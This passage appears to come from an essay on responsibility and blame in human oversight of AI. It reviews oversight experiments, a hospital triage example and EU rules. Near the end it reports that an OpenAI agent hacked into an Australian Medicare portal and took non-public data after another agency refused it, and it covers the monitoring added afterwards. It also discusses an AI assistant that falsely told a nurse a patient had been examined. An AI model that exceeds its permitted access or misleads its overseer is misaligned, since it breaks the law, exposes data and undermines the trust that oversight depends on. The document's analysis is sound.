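These participants were judging a fictional nurse, whereas Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible overseers themselves feel. Their 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into difficulty, and had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

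Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with more options, and felt that they knew less and had less causal influence. Yet they made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the one action left to them was correct. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt or how well they decided. The AI's help therefore improved safety only when it left people no choice between actions. They could still reject every action on offer, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

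Faas and colleagues say in their abstract that participants' judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between groups. In their results, however, people with one option rated the AI significantly differently from people with six. Only the ratings of the developer showed no significant change.

No one could have prevented the last crash, but people with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one. They had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, an overseer's feeling of responsibility seems to be poor evidence that she *is* responsible. The feeling still matters, because someone who thinks nothing depends on her may stop paying attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore hold that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders don't regard what it does as their own doing, however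 strict their legal duties.

Whether other people hold an overseer responsible is a further question. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 people to read about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated the human reviewer and the AI on a scale of 1 to 7:

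| Division of work | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds and organises documents, reviewer assesses the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| AI makes a recommendation, reviewer can revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| AI does most of the analysis, reviewer checks for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

A human makes the final decision in all three versions, so these participants were responding to more than whether a human was involved. They may have been responding to how much of the thinking the reviewer did, how much authority she had or how easily she could have intervened. Liu and Li acknowledge that they can't tell which, because all of these changed together. Their measure also averages answers about blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. All the participants were between 18 and 35 and lived in the same city.

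People don't always make allowances for how little an overseer can do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, then suddenly signals its driver to take over. He fails to do so and the car crashes. The versions differed in whether he had been watching the road, had been distracted by the entertainment system, or had let his mind wander.

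Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take control, but held them about 10 points more responsible than attentive drivers on a 100-point scale. They didn't assign less responsibility to drivers they thought less able, or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. Responsibility ratings didn't differ significantly between drivers who had chosen to do something else and those who had drifted off.

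Beckers and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to blame drivers who fail to react while supervising automation, because people are bad at staying alert in that role. There is still good reason to blame a driver who chose to read the news, since he caused his own inability to react, much as a drunk driver does by deciding to drink. That reason doesn't apply to a driver whose mind wandered during a long, uneventful drive. When people blame both drivers equally, they are probably making a mistake about the second, and a hospital should expect them to make the same mistake about a nurse who has watched a screen for eight hours.

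### Replacing approval with monitoring

Suppose the hospital's nurses currently approve every rating the tool gives. The managers want them to monitor a list of ratings instead and step in only when something looks wrong, which would leave more time for patients. One manager cites the triage experiments to argue that nothing important will change, because the public holds the nurse equally responsible under both arrangements.

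What matters most is how many dangerous mistakes get past the nurse. In a year, this number is

missed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of patients, *e* is the share of them whom the tool dangerously underrates, and *c* is the share of those errors that the nurse catches. To use invented figures, suppose there are 20,000 patients and the tool underrates 1% of them, or 200. If nurses catch 30% of these errors when they approve each rating, 140 get through. If they catch only 10% when they monitor, 180 do. The change would leave another 40 patients a year waiting when they need a doctor urgently.

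Blame ratings can't be used to estimate how often the nurse misses errors, because every participant reads about a case in which she has already missed one. The ratings measure how people judge her after a miss, and could be identical whether she catches 10% of errors or 90%.

Monitoring might also be safer. A nurse who approves hundreds of ratings a week may start clicking without looking, whereas one who only monitors could spend that time walking around the waiting room. To find out, the hospital could ask nurses to work through recorded cases under each arrangement, including some that the tool had dangerously underrated. If the true catch rates were 30% and 10%, about 62 of these errors under each arrangement would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more errors if only a few nurses took part. The hospital should also count false alarms and measure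 the time each arrangement takes. Since nurses are probably more alert in a test than at four in the morning, it should keep checking after any change.

If monitoring proves at least as safe, the hospital may introduce it, provided the law allows it and patients will accept it. The hospital should then consider the equal blame ratings when deciding how to treat its nurses. A monitoring nurse may have seen nothing to suggest that the man with back pain was in danger, yet people may blame her as much as they would a colleague who looked at his rating and approved it. To be fair to her, the hospital should specify in advance what it expects her to notice, and a senior manager should answer to the family for the rest.

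A hospital in the European Union whose tool counts as high-risk also has to consider Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which makes human oversight a central safeguard. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight should not satisfy the Act if the person responsible for it has a choice in name only. If they are right, a hospital could not meet its duties just by giving an "approve" button to a nurse who has no time to think.

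### When the system misleads its overseer

In the earlier example, a nurse sends a man with back pain home because the hospital's AI assistant falsely told her that a doctor had examined him. Whether she has an excuse is a separate question from whether the hospital must change her job.

The experiments on manipulation help her less than one might expect. She drew a sensible conclusion from false information, so her reasoning was not bypassed, as it was by the drug in Murray and Lombrozo's story. She also did not knowingly do wrong, unlike the man who hacks a bank for an AI in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*.

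Her excuse is ignorance, which is a good one unless she should have known better. People seem to reason this way in at least some cases. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had participants classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous with the help of an AI app, then read about someone who was poisoned after the AI made a wrong recommendation. How much they blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party had been obliged and able to prevent the poisoning. By contrast, the drivers' perceived ability made no difference. Perhaps people excuse a false belief more readily than a lapse of attention, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

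Whether the nurse should have known better may depend on what happened before the man arrived. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. He has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later can't avoid a crash, he is responsible because he neglected the check. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed and he did not, that person may be responsible instead. The designers should also have made the system possible to check.

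By the same reasoning, the nurse may be to blame if she was trained to check the man's record and didn't. If the hospital gave her no access to it, the people who designed her job may be to blame instead.

The hospital has to redesign the role whether or not the nurse was at fault. If she was blameless, the next nurse could do everything right and still send a dying patient home. If she was careless, other tired nurses will be too, and it would be reckless to rely on them never making a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies a principle to software teams that also fits here: responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. An engineer may have permission to cancel a release but be unable to see the information that would tell her to do so. Her employer can either give her that information or stop describing her as the person responsible.

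Survey researchers tend to ask only about blame. They could also ask whether the hospital has a duty to change the nurse's role, and check whether people who blame the nurse are less likely to say it does. If they are, a hospital that publicly blames its nurse may be reducing the pressure on itself to fix the problem.

### The Medicare breach

A recent incident raised several of these questions. In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending, its assigned task, and had failed to get non-public data from another agency before it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

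Nobody could sensibly have approved each of the agent's steps. Baum and colleagues argue that continuous approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, so people must also set its limits before it starts and specify when it has to hand a decision back to them. OpenAI has since changed its oversight. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company now monitors models in training in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in a way they shouldn't (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

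Kwon also apologised and admitted that the company's response had been inadequate. In doing so he answered for the breach, although nobody had established who, if anyone, deserved blame for what the agent did.

It is easier to find people responsible for the delay in reporting the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Kwon explained that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. People made that decision, and the unpredictability of learning machines played no part in it, so even someone who believes there was a responsibility gap for the break-in can hold people at OpenAI responsible for the delay.

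The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) mentions an August survey, taken before the public knew about the breach, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The government could reasonably use the survey to predict support for new rules, such as the mandatory breach reporting that Kwon said OpenAI would accept. But the survey has no bearing on who was at fault for the delay, and only tests of the new alarm can show whether it would have stopped the agent.
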